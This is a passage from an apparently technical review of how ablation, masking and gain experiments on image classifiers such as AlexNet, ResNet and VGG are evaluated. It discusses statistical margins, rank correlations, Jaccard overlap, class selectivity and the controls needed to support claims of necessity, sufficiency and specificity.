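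Kousar and Zia chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points after a pilot run but before the main run. The average content effect in MambaVision-T fell well within it. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of two medical image classifiers, also reports the smallest margin that would have passed, so readers can apply their own standard. For MambaVision-T, that margin would be just over 0.044 percentage points.

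A single mask may not allow such a precise conclusion. If the two networks' predictions differ on 1,300 images, the 90% interval extends about 0.12 points to either side of the measured difference. That is too wide to fit within a margin of 0.10, even if the measured difference is zero. The interval could fit only if the predictions differed on fewer than about 920 images. Kousar and Zia could reach their margin because they averaged over 12 blocks and ten shuffles.

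### What top-1 accuracy leaves out

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five possible outcomes for an image: the prediction stays correct, becomes wrong, becomes correct, stays wrong with the same label, or changes from one wrong label to another. Only changes between correct and wrong affect top-1 accuracy.

Two other measures give more detail. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The rank is the number of classes with a higher score than the correct one, so it is 0 for a correct prediction. In this example, A is the correct class:

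| Edit | Scores of A, B, C | Top-1 | Probability of A | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 0 | correct | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Halve all scores | 1.5, 1, 0 | correct | 0.55 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Lower A slightly | 1.9, 2, 0 | wrong | 0.44 | −0.81 | 1 |
| Lower A a lot | −1, 2, 0 | wrong | 0.04 | −3.17 | 2 |

Halving all the scores makes the network less confident without changing the order of the classes, so only the log-probability changes. The last two edits count as the same error under top-1 accuracy, but the other measures distinguish a near miss from a severe error.

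When Kousar and Zia ablated L3B3 in MambaVision-T, accuracy fell but the average probability of the correct class rose. The model is normally underconfident, with an average confidence of 61% and an accuracy of 82%. An edit that makes it more confident can therefore raise the average probability of the correct class while causing more errors.

Rank helps separate changes in confidence from changes in the order of the classes. For L2B4, the controls reduced the log-probability slightly more than the real ablation did. But the average of log(1 + rank) rose by 0.0238 with the real ablation, 0.0235 with the shuffled control and 0.0229 with sign flips, so the effect on the order of the classes was nearly the same. The content shares of MambaVision-T and Swin-T are similar when measured by accuracy, but they are 0.06 and 0.37 when measured by rank.

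Kharyuk and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy as "a strong averaging" and suggest more specific scores, such as per-class accuracy. They found the problem most apparent in ResNet18, the network most resistant to distortions in their experiments. Rank would be particularly useful for raw masks, which can shrink nearly all activations at a checkpoint. If this mainly scales down the class scores, the log-probability will change much more than the rank. A large change in rank would mean the mask has changed which classes the network favours.

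## What the masks did in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18

Kharyuk and colleagues ran each network with its masks on plain images, then on images altered by one augmentation at a time. They expected a mask made from the greyscale scores, for example, to behave differently on greyscale images than on plain ones. They also tested whether strengthening the most sensitive activations pushed the network towards particular classes.

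### Accuracy before any masking

Converting the validation images to greyscale reduced top-1 accuracy from 56.3% to 34.0% in AlexNet, from 68.9% to 55.0% in VGG11 and from 69.7% to 55.9% in ResNet18. This table gives the percentage-point drop that each augmentation caused on its own. For augmentations with random parameters, Kharyuk and colleagues used three random versions of every image.

| Augmentation | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
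|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 22.4 | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| Greyscale | 22.4 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Erasing | 16.6 | 10.1 | 12.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 11.2 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Contrast | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Saturation | 9.3 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Brightness | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Rolling | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Blurred ellipse | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Sharpening | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

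Colour changes and erasing reduced accuracy the most in AlexNet and ResNet18, while in VGG11 blur reduced it slightly more than erasing did. AlexNet lost about 40% of its accuracy on greyscale images, and the other two networks lost about 20%. ResNet18 lost the smallest proportion of its accuracy under most augmentations, although VGG11 lost less with erasing and very slightly less with sharpening and the blurred ellipse.

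### Turning accuracies into profiles

Running a network with all 17 masks for one variable and one type of score gives 17 accuracies, which form a profile. Kharyuk and colleagues made one profile from plain images and another from augmented images, using the same masks for both, and calculated the Spearman correlation between them. This correlation compares only the order of the values:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

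Here *n* is the number of masks. The following example uses invented accuracies for four masks:

| Mask | Plain images | Greyscale images | Rank, plain | Rank, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 53% | 31% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 22% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 12% | 6% | 4 | 4 |

Masks A and B swap ranks, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If A had scored 32% on greyscale images, the correlation would be 1, even though greyscale nearly halves most of the accuracies.

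With 17 masks, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation only to 0.998. Kharyuk and colleagues don't state the length of a profile, but nearly all of their published correlations match values the formula gives for *n* = 17, such as 0.998, 0.995 and 0.993.

They reasoned that a mask and an augmentation that act on the same activations should disturb the network in related ways. The profile for augmented images should then differ more from the profile for plain images than with a mask from an unrelated variable. They therefore took a low correlation for a matching pair, such as greyscale masks on greyscale images, as evidence that the scores had correctly identified the activations sensitive to greyscale.

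Most correlations should be high whatever the masks select. Removing half of the positions will usually do more damage than halving the activations at a tenth of them, on both plain and augmented images, which is enough to keep much of the order the same. The comparison with other masks is therefore more informative than the correlation itself.

### Results for matching masks and augmentations

The table shows the correlations for eight matching pairs. Bold marks cases where the matching mask gave a lower correlation than every other mask tested on the same images.

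| Augmentation | AlexNet, Shapley | AlexNet, first-order | VGG11, Shapley | VGG11, first-order | ResNet18, Shapley | ResNet18, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | **0.730** | **0.716** | **0.650** | **0.576** | **0.971** | **0.968** |
| Saturation | **0.816** | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Erasing | **0.821** | 0.819 | **0.858** | **0.880** | **0.978** | 0.998 |
| Contrast | 0.904 | **0.853** | 0.917 | 0.873 | **0.961** | **0.949** |
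| Gaussian blur | **0.917** | **0.919** | 0.968 | **0.880** | **0.936** | **0.968** |
| Greyscale | **0.919** | **0.949** | **0.875** | **0.843** | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| Rolling | **0.924** | **0.924** | 0.988 | **0.944** | 0.995 | **0.993** |
| Brightness | **0.936** | **0.939** | **0.929** | **0.853** | 0.980 | 0.985 |

Kharyuk and colleagues consider blur, greyscale, erasing and hue the clearest matches. Hue in VGG11 had the lowest correlation, 0.576, so a mask typically moved four or five places in the ranking of 17. Horizontal flipping had the highest correlations, at least 0.993 in every network. Flipping images hardly affects accuracy, so the masks had almost no difference to reveal.

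In AlexNet, the matching mask gave the lowest correlation for eight of the twelve augmentations, with both Shapley effects and first-order indices. In VGG11 it did so for five with Shapley effects and eight with first-order indices, and in ResNet18 for four with each. If every mask were equally likely to give the lowest correlation, the expected number would be about 1.3, because the first set of augmentations has eight variables to choose from and the second has ten. The scores therefore contain some information about which augmentation a position responds to, at least in AlexNet and VGG11.

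The evidence from ResNet18 is much weaker because almost all its correlations are close to 1. Its first-order mask for rolling counts as a match at 0.993, but the next lowest value is 0.995. A single swap between neighbouring masks would make a difference that small, and two masks with nearly equal accuracies could swap places by chance.

Total Sobol indices mostly failed the test. In AlexNet, the matching total-index mask gave the lowest correlation for only one of the eight augmentations in the table, greyscale. For erasing and hue, the matching mask gave the highest correlation in both AlexNet and VGG11. Kharyuk and colleagues attribute the poor results to the interactions that the total index includes. That would explain why the masks don't distinguish the augmentations, but not why the matching mask had the least effect on the order for erasing and hue.

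### Masks from other variables as a partial control

If a thresholded mask for blur has a distinctive effect on blurred images and a thresholded mask for erasing with the same *q* and α does not, the number of edited positions can't explain the difference.

Some mismatches make sense. For images with altered saturation, VGG11's hue masks gave correlations of about 0.75 with both types of score, and the saturation masks gave about 0.88. The same channels tend to be sensitive to both hue and saturation, so the masks probably overlap. For sharpened images in AlexNet, the Shapley mask for blur gave 0.924 and the Shapley mask for sharpening gave 0.988. Blurring and sharpening change the same property of an image, though the blur varies in strength and the sharpening is fixed.

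One mismatch in AlexNet is harder to explain. For erased images, the first-order mask for the order of the augmentations gave 0.772, lower than the 0.819 for the erasing mask. The first-order indices for the order are very low, so their ranking may be mostly sampling error. If so, the order mask selects positions almost at random, which makes it an accidental shuffled control, and the erasing mask did no better than that control. In VGG11, the same comparison went as expected, with 0.997 for the order mask and 0.880 for the erasing mask.

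The main text doesn't describe any deliberately shuffled masks, so it isn't clear how much the correlations would vary among random selections of positions. Masks for different variables can also select activations of different sizes or in different parts of the image. An erasing mask could have a distinctive effect on erased images just because it happens to select large activations near the centre. A size-matched control would help rule this out.

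The correlation also doesn't show the direction of the effect. Removing the positions most sensitive to blur might make blurred images harder to classify, because the network loses information it needs, or easier, because it loses the activations that blur distorts most. Either effect could reorder the masks and lower the correlation, so only the accuracies can distinguish them.

### Clusters of similar profiles

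Kharyuk and colleagues also grouped the profiles with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each profile in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They defined the distance between two profiles as

distance = √(1 − |ρ|)

so a correlation of 0.998 gives a distance of about 0.05 and a correlation of 0.576 gives 0.65.

Profiles from the same mask variable tended to group together regardless of augmentation, especially in ResNet18. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that the masks affected these networks more than the augmentations did. If so, ResNet18's high correlations may reflect strong masks that damage plain and augmented images in the same order, rather than resistance to masking.

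Some matching pairs remained separate until the large groups merged: blur and erasing in AlexNet, and erasing, greyscale and rolling in VGG11. Colour changes in the second set merged early in all three networks, which fits the overlap between their masks.

### The missing accuracies

The main text gives correlations between accuracy profiles but not the accuracies themselves. It doesn't report how far accuracy fell under the raw mask, whether it fell less under the inverted mask, or whether halving the selected activations reduced it more than raising them by half. If the scores were small, the raw mask would have removed nearly everything, but the published correlations don't show whether this happened.

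The data that Kharyuk and colleagues deposited can answer these questions. One archive contains the five highest-scoring classes and the class scores for the masked runs. The description doesn't mention a table of accuracies, but anyone can calculate them by counting how often the first of the five classes is correct:

```python
top1 = (top5_classes[:, 0] == correct_class).mean()
```

Doing this for each mask, with and without augmentation, would give the size and direction of each change in percentage points. The saved predictions would also allow paired comparisons between masks applied to the same images. The record links to a companion deposit based on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, which could help check whether the pattern depends on ImageNet.

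### Did the masks favour the sensitive classes?

Kharyuk and colleagues used the sensitivity scores in the final layer to find the five classes whose scores respond most to each augmentation. They then multiplied the most sensitive activations at the convolutional checkpoints by α = 1.5, applied the same augmentation to the images, and recorded the network's five highest-scoring classes. If the selected activations support the sensitive classes, those classes should appear among the top five more often.

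They measured the overlap between the two sets of five classes with the Jaccard index:

J = number of classes in both sets / number of classes in either set

If two sets of five classes share *k* classes, their Jaccard index is J = k / (10 − k). One shared class gives 0.111, two give 0.250 and three give 0.429. Two random sets of five from 1,000 classes share at least one class about 2.5% of the time, so their average Jaccard index is about 0.0028.

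The chance level can be somewhat higher if the sensitive classes resemble one another. Suppose a network puts every class in its top five equally often, but "screen", "monitor" and "television" always appear together. Three shared classes contribute more than three times as much to the index as one, which raises the average. The average still can't exceed 0.005, its value if all five sensitive classes always appeared together.

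These are the average indices for the first-order scores, for selected augmentations. The column headings give the share of positions that the mask strengthened:

| Network and augmentation | Top 50% (q = 0.5) | Top 40% (q = 0.6) | Top 30% (q = 0.7) | Top 20% (q = 0.8) | Top 10% (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, erasing | 0.0672 | 0.0791 | 0.0883 | 0.1007 | 0.1373 |
| VGG11, erasing | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
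| ResNet18, erasing | 0.0024 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 |
| ResNet18, contrast | 0.0812 | 0.0834 | 0.0872 | 0.0888 | 0.0661 |
| ResNet18, hue | 0.0468 | 0.0397 | 0.0305 | 0.0310 | 0.0325 |
| ResNet18, saturation | 0.0058 | 0.0127 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0176 |
| ResNet18, greyscale | 0.0139 | 0.0155 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
| VGG11, saturation | 0.0126 | 0.0098 | 0.0075 | 0.0056 | 0.0049 |

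The most prominent result came from erasing in AlexNet, where the index rose from 0.067 at q = 0.5 to 0.137 at q = 0.9, or from about 24 to 49 times the level for random sets. The five sensitive classes were the mostly rectangular objects mentioned earlier, including "screen", "television" and "monitor". An average of 0.137 could mean that nearly every image had one or two of these classes among its predictions, or that about a third of the images had three and the rest had none.

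In ResNet18, the index reached 0.089 for contrast and 0.047 for hue. The classes most sensitive to contrast included "jigsaw puzzle", whose pictures have bright colours and sharp edges between the pieces. Of the 36 combinations of network and augmentation, no others exceeded 0.02 at any *q*. Most values were close to the chance level, and some were far below it. For blur in ResNet18, the index was 0.0001 at *q* = 0.5, so the sensitive classes appeared less often than they would by chance.

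### What caused AlexNet's preference for screens?

The main text gives no Jaccard index for erased images without a mask, so AlexNet's result is hard to interpret. AlexNet may classify a photograph with a filled rectangle as a screen even without a mask. That would also explain why "screen" is sensitive to erasing.

The index's increase with *q* adds to this concern, because the mask edits fewer positions as *q* rises and would edit none at *q* = 1. As *q* approaches 1, the index should therefore approach its value for erased images without a mask. If that value is above 0.137, the mask reduced AlexNet's preference for screens instead of causing it.

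Another explanation is that raising a few highly sensitive positions has a more specific effect than raising half of the checkpoint, which is closer to scaling everything. If so, the index might rise up to q = 0.9 and fall somewhere between 0.9 and 1. Running AlexNet on the erased images without a mask would distinguish between these explanations.

The greyscale result in ResNet18 is consistent with the mask causing the overlap. The index fell from 0.014 at q = 0.5 to 0.003, about the chance level, as the mask edited fewer positions. But the effect was small even at its highest, and a shuffled mask might produce it too.

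Different networks also gave different results for the same classes. The five ResNet18 classes most sensitive to erasing, ranked by first-order index, included "television", "monitor" and "screen", as in AlexNet, but ResNet18's Jaccard index for erasing never exceeded 0.0055. VGG11's list began with "warthog", "tree frog" and "scuba diver", and its Jaccard index stayed below the chance level. Strengthening activations sensitive to erasing doesn't generally make a network predict rectangular objects.

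Kharyuk and colleagues still think that many classes without a matching bias in the predictions are correctly identified. They support this by looking for a visual link between the class and the augmentation. For example, "tree frog" was sensitive to greyscale in all three networks, and they suggest that the pictures are mainly green, so the networks rely on something other than colour. But pictures full of one colour could equally explain why a network does rely on colour. With 1,000 classes, such explanations are easy to find afterwards, and they are much weaker evidence than a prediction made before looking at the classes.

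Very low Jaccard indices may still be informative. Kharyuk and colleagues propose looking for classes that a mask systematically suppresses as well as those it favours. An activation can count against a class, so strengthening it could push that class out of the top five. This appears in the current test as a lack of overlap, even if the mask has changed the predictions considerably.

### More detailed profiles

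Kharyuk and colleagues regard their profiles as only an initial look at the trends, because top-1 accuracy averages over many predictions. If a greyscale mask made a network miss 200 more frog pictures and 200 fewer dog pictures, its overall accuracy, and so its place in the profile, would stay the same.

Besides per-class accuracy, they suggest using confusion matrices, or combining either with other measures. A confusion matrix counts how often images of each class receive each possible label, so it would show whether the network mislabeled the frogs as lizards or as leaves. With per-class accuracy, a profile of 17 masks would contain 17,000 values instead of 17. Each value would also be much noisier, because each class has only 50 validation images and one image changes the class's accuracy by two percentage points.

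## How removing selected channels changes overall and per-class accuracy

Ablation studies began to report per-class accuracy because of a dispute about channels that respond mainly to one class. Researchers often examined such channels to explain what a network had learned. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing them lowers accuracy more than removing other channels.

### Class selectivity and overall damage

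Morcos and colleagues used the class selectivity index to measure how strongly a channel prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A channel's class selectivity index is calculated from its activations, averaged over all positions and then over the images of each class. The index is (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average for all the other classes. It is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A channel that averages 3 for spiders and 1 for everything else has an index of 2/4, or 0.5.

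A channel with a low index can still be informative. If it averages 1 for half of ImageNet's classes and 0 for the other half, its index is only 0.33, although its activation rules out half of the possible labels. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which also counts the information a channel carries about many classes, and got similar results.

Researchers zeroed one unit at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the effect of removing a unit. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was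 no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

Depth may explain part of the negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage. In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity rose with depth while the damage fell, which would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones.

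### One class can collapse unnoticed

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage. This invented example for the ImageNet validation set shows how:

| | Correct, "black widow" | Correct, other 999 classes | Overall top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | 40 of 50 | 34,960 of 49,950 | 70.00% |
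| One channel removed | 0 of 50 | 34,960 of 49,950 | 69.92% |
| Another channel removed | 0 of 50 | 35,000 of 49,950 | 70.00% |

In the second row, the network no longer recognises any black widow, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. In the third row, overall accuracy doesn't fall, because the network now gets 40 other images right. This could happen if the unedited network had mistaken some other spiders for black widows.

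Zhou and colleagues removed single channels from AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, which has 365 scene classes. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so these two classes account for about half of the overall drop. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

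More than half of the channels in that layer caused an accuracy drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Removing selective channels tended to lower accuracy more in the worst-affected class, even though it lowered overall accuracy less. The sum of a filter's absolute weights predicted both the overall drop and the drop in the worst-affected class.

Chance partly determines which class appears worst affected, because that class has the lowest of many noisy results. Suppose an edit changes 5% of predictions, with losses and gains equally likely in every class. With 200 test images per class, as in the Places experiment, the worst of 365 classes would typically lose about 5 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 50 images per class, the worst of 1,000 classes would lose about 10. The losses for "youth hostel" and "waterfall" are far larger than this. For smaller losses,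 an experimenter can use half the images to find the worst class and the other half to measure its drop.

Zhou and colleagues also compared channels with random directions. At any location in a layer, the activations of all *n* channels form a list of *n* numbers, or a vector **a**. Zeroing a channel removes one entry of this vector. For the comparison, they rotated the vector at random, zeroed one entry and rotated it back, which gives

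edited **a** = **a** − (**q** · **a**) **q**

where **q** is a random vector of length 1. This removes a particular mixture of all the channels. A rotation keeps the sum of squared activations constant, so a random direction holds as much squared activation as a channel on average, although single channels can hold much more.

In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing single channels lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny. This supports the idea that single channels specialise in certain classes, although the evidence would be stronger if each channel were compared with a random direction matched in size.

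### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective channels. Training fits the later layers to the channels that are present, so removing a channel tests only how much the trained network depends on it. A different network might have learned the task equally well with less selective channels.

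To test this, they trained networks with an additional term in the loss:

loss = classification loss − λ × average selectivity

A negative λ penalises selectivity and a positive λ rewards it. With λ = −1, the average selectivity of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With λ = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the selectivity term. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, which fell to about 25% with λ = 5.

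A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 20. The most selective mixtures of channels that Leavitt and Morcos could find also became less selective, so selectivity hadn't simply moved from single channels into mixtures.

These results are consistent with the accuracy drops that Zhou and colleagues measured. An ordinary network can depend on its bed channel to recognise bedrooms even if another network could recognise them without one. Like channel removal, sensitivity masks can test whether a trained AlexNet relies on activations sensitive to greyscale, but not whether it had to develop them.

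Class selectivity is also a different property from sensitivity to an augmentation. Morcos and colleagues didn't test selectivity for simpler image features. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing channels selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones. The results for classes may therefore not apply to properties such as blur or hue.

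### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

An experimenter who says that a group of channels "matters" for a class may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the network does worse without the channels | remove them | remove other channels, with a change of similar size |
| Sufficiency: the channels are enough to produce the prediction | keep only them, or amplify them | keep or amplify other channels |
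| Specificity: the damage is limited to certain classes | remove them | measure the other classes under the same edit |

Removing channels that detect edges might lower accuracy on every class, which would suggest that the channels are necessary but not that they are specific to any one class. If two groups of channels can each identify black widows, each group may be sufficient without being necessary.

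### Contribution decomposition in ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues chose channels by their effect on the output instead of their activations. A simple measure of a channel's contribution to a class score is its activation times the gradient, summed over positions. For a small edit, this also predicts how a mask changes the score.

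The gradient can miss an effect when a later unit is switched off, so the main method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of small steps from a baseline image to the actual one. When computed exactly, the contributions of all channels in a layer add up to the difference between the two images' scores. A channel's contribution can be negative, so a strongly active channel may lower the predicted class's score.

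Melander and colleagues calculated how much each channel in ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each image's contributions from a few recurring patterns. Each pattern, or mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. They used class labels only after training, to find the modes most active for each class.

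Removing the 2% of channels with the highest weights in the two modes that best matched "black widow" sharply reduced accuracy on black widows but left accuracy on other classes largely unaffected. With only those channels kept, the network classified black widows accurately but not other classes.

Across a sample of classes, fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate the target class when they were chosen from contribution modes rather than activation modes. The method also worked for dogs, a broader category. Removing channels associated with dogs from late blocks left the network unable to classify dogs but largely able to classify everything else.

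The comparison with other classes is good evidence of specificity, because it uses the same edit. The evidence of necessity is less complete, because Melander and colleagues removed equal percentages of channels when comparing them with activation modes but didn't match the size of the changes. They also found the modes and tested the edits on the same validation images, so the effects on new photographs may be somewhat smaller.

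Accuracy on the target class is a weak test of sufficiency, because a network that labels every image "black widow" gets all 50 black widows right and everything else wrong. To rule this out, the experimenter needs to count how often the network predicts each class:

```python
hits = torch.bincount(labels[predicted == labels], minlength=1000)
class_accuracy = hits / 50
times_predicted = torch.bincount(predicted, minlength=1000)
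```

A perfect classifier would predict "black widow" 50 times on the validation set. If the edited network predicts it 40,000 times, the remaining channels bias the network towards that class without distinguishing black widow images from others.

The method worked less well in ViT-B, a vision transformer. Removing a whole attention layer or MLP in one block lowered performance by only about 10%, which limits the effect of removing selected units within it. In the later half of the network, removing a class's most active features from the main stream of information between blocks lowered performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Some of these features seem to represent a class while making the model less likely to predict it.

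### Eight filters in a CIFAR-10 network

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested removing and amplifying filters in a small 224-filter network. Their system stores statistics about each filter and answers plain-language questions, such as which filters respond to dogs.

For each filter, they calculated what share of its average activation came from each of the ten classes. The more unequal the shares, the higher the selectivity:

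selectivity = 1 − H(shares) / log 10

H is the entropy, which is highest when all shares are equal. The formula as printed gives only one score per filter, so it can't rank the classes for each filter. That ranking presumably comes from the shares.

They then selected only filters whose top class was the target. This rule matters because a filter may respond to several classes. Filter 81, for instance, responded most to dogs and second most to cats. Earlier in the project, when they gave the network a picture of a dog and amplified all filters associated with cats, it sometimes became more confident that the picture showed a dog.

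| Edit to eight filters | How they chose the filters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | target is the top class | accuracy falls by 38.3 points |
| Set to zero | at random | accuracy falls by 3.6 points |
| Multiply by 30, 50 or 70 | target is the top class | 76.3% of predictions switch to the target |
| Multiply by 30, 50 or 70 | selectivity, without the top-class rule | 58.9% switch |
| Multiply by 30, 50 or 70 | at random | 6.7% switch |

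The removal test used only images that the unedited network classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the channels lowered it to 61.7%. The text gives 100 images per class, but a table caption gives 1,000. The smaller number is more plausible because the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 images per class, and the network would have to classify all of them correctly for the larger number to be right.

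When a test includes only images that the network originally classified correctly, an edit can lower accuracy but cannot raise it. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 80%, and an edit makes 10% of its correct predictions wrong and corrects 20% of its errors. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% on the images it originally classified correctly, but only from 80% to 76% on the full test set. The 38.3-point drop is therefore not directly comparable with a drop in top-1 accuracy on a full test set.

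Removing the selected filters lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all ten classes, but for deer the difference was only 4.7 points. The average difference grew from 11.2 points with three filters removed to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, so the network relies on several of these filters.

This is strong evidence that the choice of filters matters, but the control matches only the number of filters removed. Dog-selective filters are especially active on pictures of dogs, so zeroing them probably changes the activations more than zeroing random filters does. Chouman and colleagues report the damage only for the class whose filters they removed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the class depends on those filters, but without results for the other nine classes, it doesn't show that the damage is specific to that class.

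The goal of the amplification test was to change each of the ten classes into each of the other nine. A trial succeeded if the network switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1. Each of the 90 pairs of classes was tested at three strengths, so the 270 trials are not independent, but the gap between 76.3% and 6.7% is too large for this to explain.

Multiplying an activation by 30 or more takes it far beyond its normal range. The result shows that the filters can push the network towards a class, but not that their normal activations are enough to produce the prediction. Multiplying by 10 succeeded in only 44% of trials, and a mask with α = 1.5 is far weaker.

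### Testing a ranking from both ends

If a score identifies important channels, removing the highest-scoring ones should do more damage than removing random ones, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should do less. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) ran all three tests on pictures of Birman cats.

The method reconstructs an image from each channel and measures how much of the reconstruction's energy falls within a chosen region. Shu ranked the channels using the tail in one photograph, then removed them in the same order for every Birman test image. With 70% of the channels gone, the average probability assigned to "Birman" was:

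| Order of removal | Probability of "Birman" |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.61 |
| Random, 50 orders | 0.83 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.88 |

The ranking is informative at both ends, although the low-ranked channels differ only slightly from random ones. These results are probabilities and don't directly measure accuracy. A network that gave the Birman class a probability of 0.61 on every Birman image would still classify them all correctly, because no other class could exceed 0.39. Shu reports no probabilities for other breeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tail channels matter specifically for Birmans.

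In a similar test of thresholded masks, the experimenter could edit the tenth of positions with the lowest sensitivity scores and the tenth with the highest, and compare each with random positions.

### Gain that improves performance

Changing selected channels doesn't always lower accuracy. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) used gain to imitate attention, which strengthens the response of neurons that prefer what a person is looking for.

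Twenty separate classifiers, each detecting one category, replaced the last layer of VGG-16. The test images were difficult because each combined several photographs, either two laid over each other or four in a grid. Without gain applied to the activations, the classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gain for each channel depended on its tuning value *f*, which is positive if the channel responds more than usual to the target category and negative if it responds less:

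multiplier = 1 + β × f

With a strength β of 0.75, the edit multiplies a channel with a typical *f* of 0.38 by 1.285 and a channel with an *f* of −0.38 by 0.715. It strengthens some channels and weakens others, but changes them less than a thresholded mask with α = 1.5 or 0.5 does.

Lindsay and Miller scaled the activity of channels at the last convolutional layer according to their tuning for the target category. This raised accuracy by 18.8 points on overlaid images and 22.8 on grids, though they chose the best strength for each category, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. Reversing the tuning values lowered performance, and scaling activity without regard to tuning didn't improve it, so the improvement depended on which channels they strengthened.

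Gradients also showed how each channel's activity should change to improve detection. In the middle layers, gains based on gradients worked better than gains based on tuning. Even near the output, some channels that strongly preferred a category had negative gradients, so strengthening them made the network less likely to detect that category.

The experimenter specified which category to detect and used different gains for each one, so the improvement doesn't show that VGG-16's original activations were badly scaled. A fixed mask is applied without such information about the individual image. Detecting one category is also easier than choosing among 1,000, because the network doesn't have to distinguish the other categories from each other.

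Luo, Roads and Love (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept all 1,000 classes. For each target, they trained a separate set of 512 multipliers, one per channel after the fourth block of VGG-16. They tested the network on a famous photograph in which a dalmatian is hard to see. The unedited network's top prediction was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5%. With the multipliers for "dalmatian", the top prediction was the correct label, at 55%.

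As the strength of the same multipliers increased, the network correctly detected more dalmatians but also reported more dalmatians in images without them. At moderate strength, it became better at distinguishing the target from other classes, even though it also reported the target more often. Lindsay and Miller found a similar trade-off, and at high strengths the false alarms outweighed the benefit.

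On ImageNet, even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the improvement. Suppose a gain raises the number of correctly classified dalmatians from 35 to 45 out of 50, but also makes the network label 50 of the other 49,950 images as dalmatians. If 35 of those 50 were previously correct, the network makes 10 new correct predictions and loses 35. Accuracy for dalmatians rises by 20 percentage points, while overall top-1 accuracy falls by 0.05 points.

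## Why a small drop in accuracy does not show that a unit is unused

A network can use a unit for every image and still give the same answers without it. Suppose two identical units each add 3 to the score of class A, and class B scores 2.5:

| Removed | Score of A | Score of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2.5 | A |
| Either unit | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Both units | 0 | 2.5 | B |

Suppose two units supply all the evidence for class A, and either one is enough for the network to choose A. When A is the correct class, removing one unit at a time causes no errors, so a test of single units would rate both as unimportant. Yet the network fails on these images when both units are removed.

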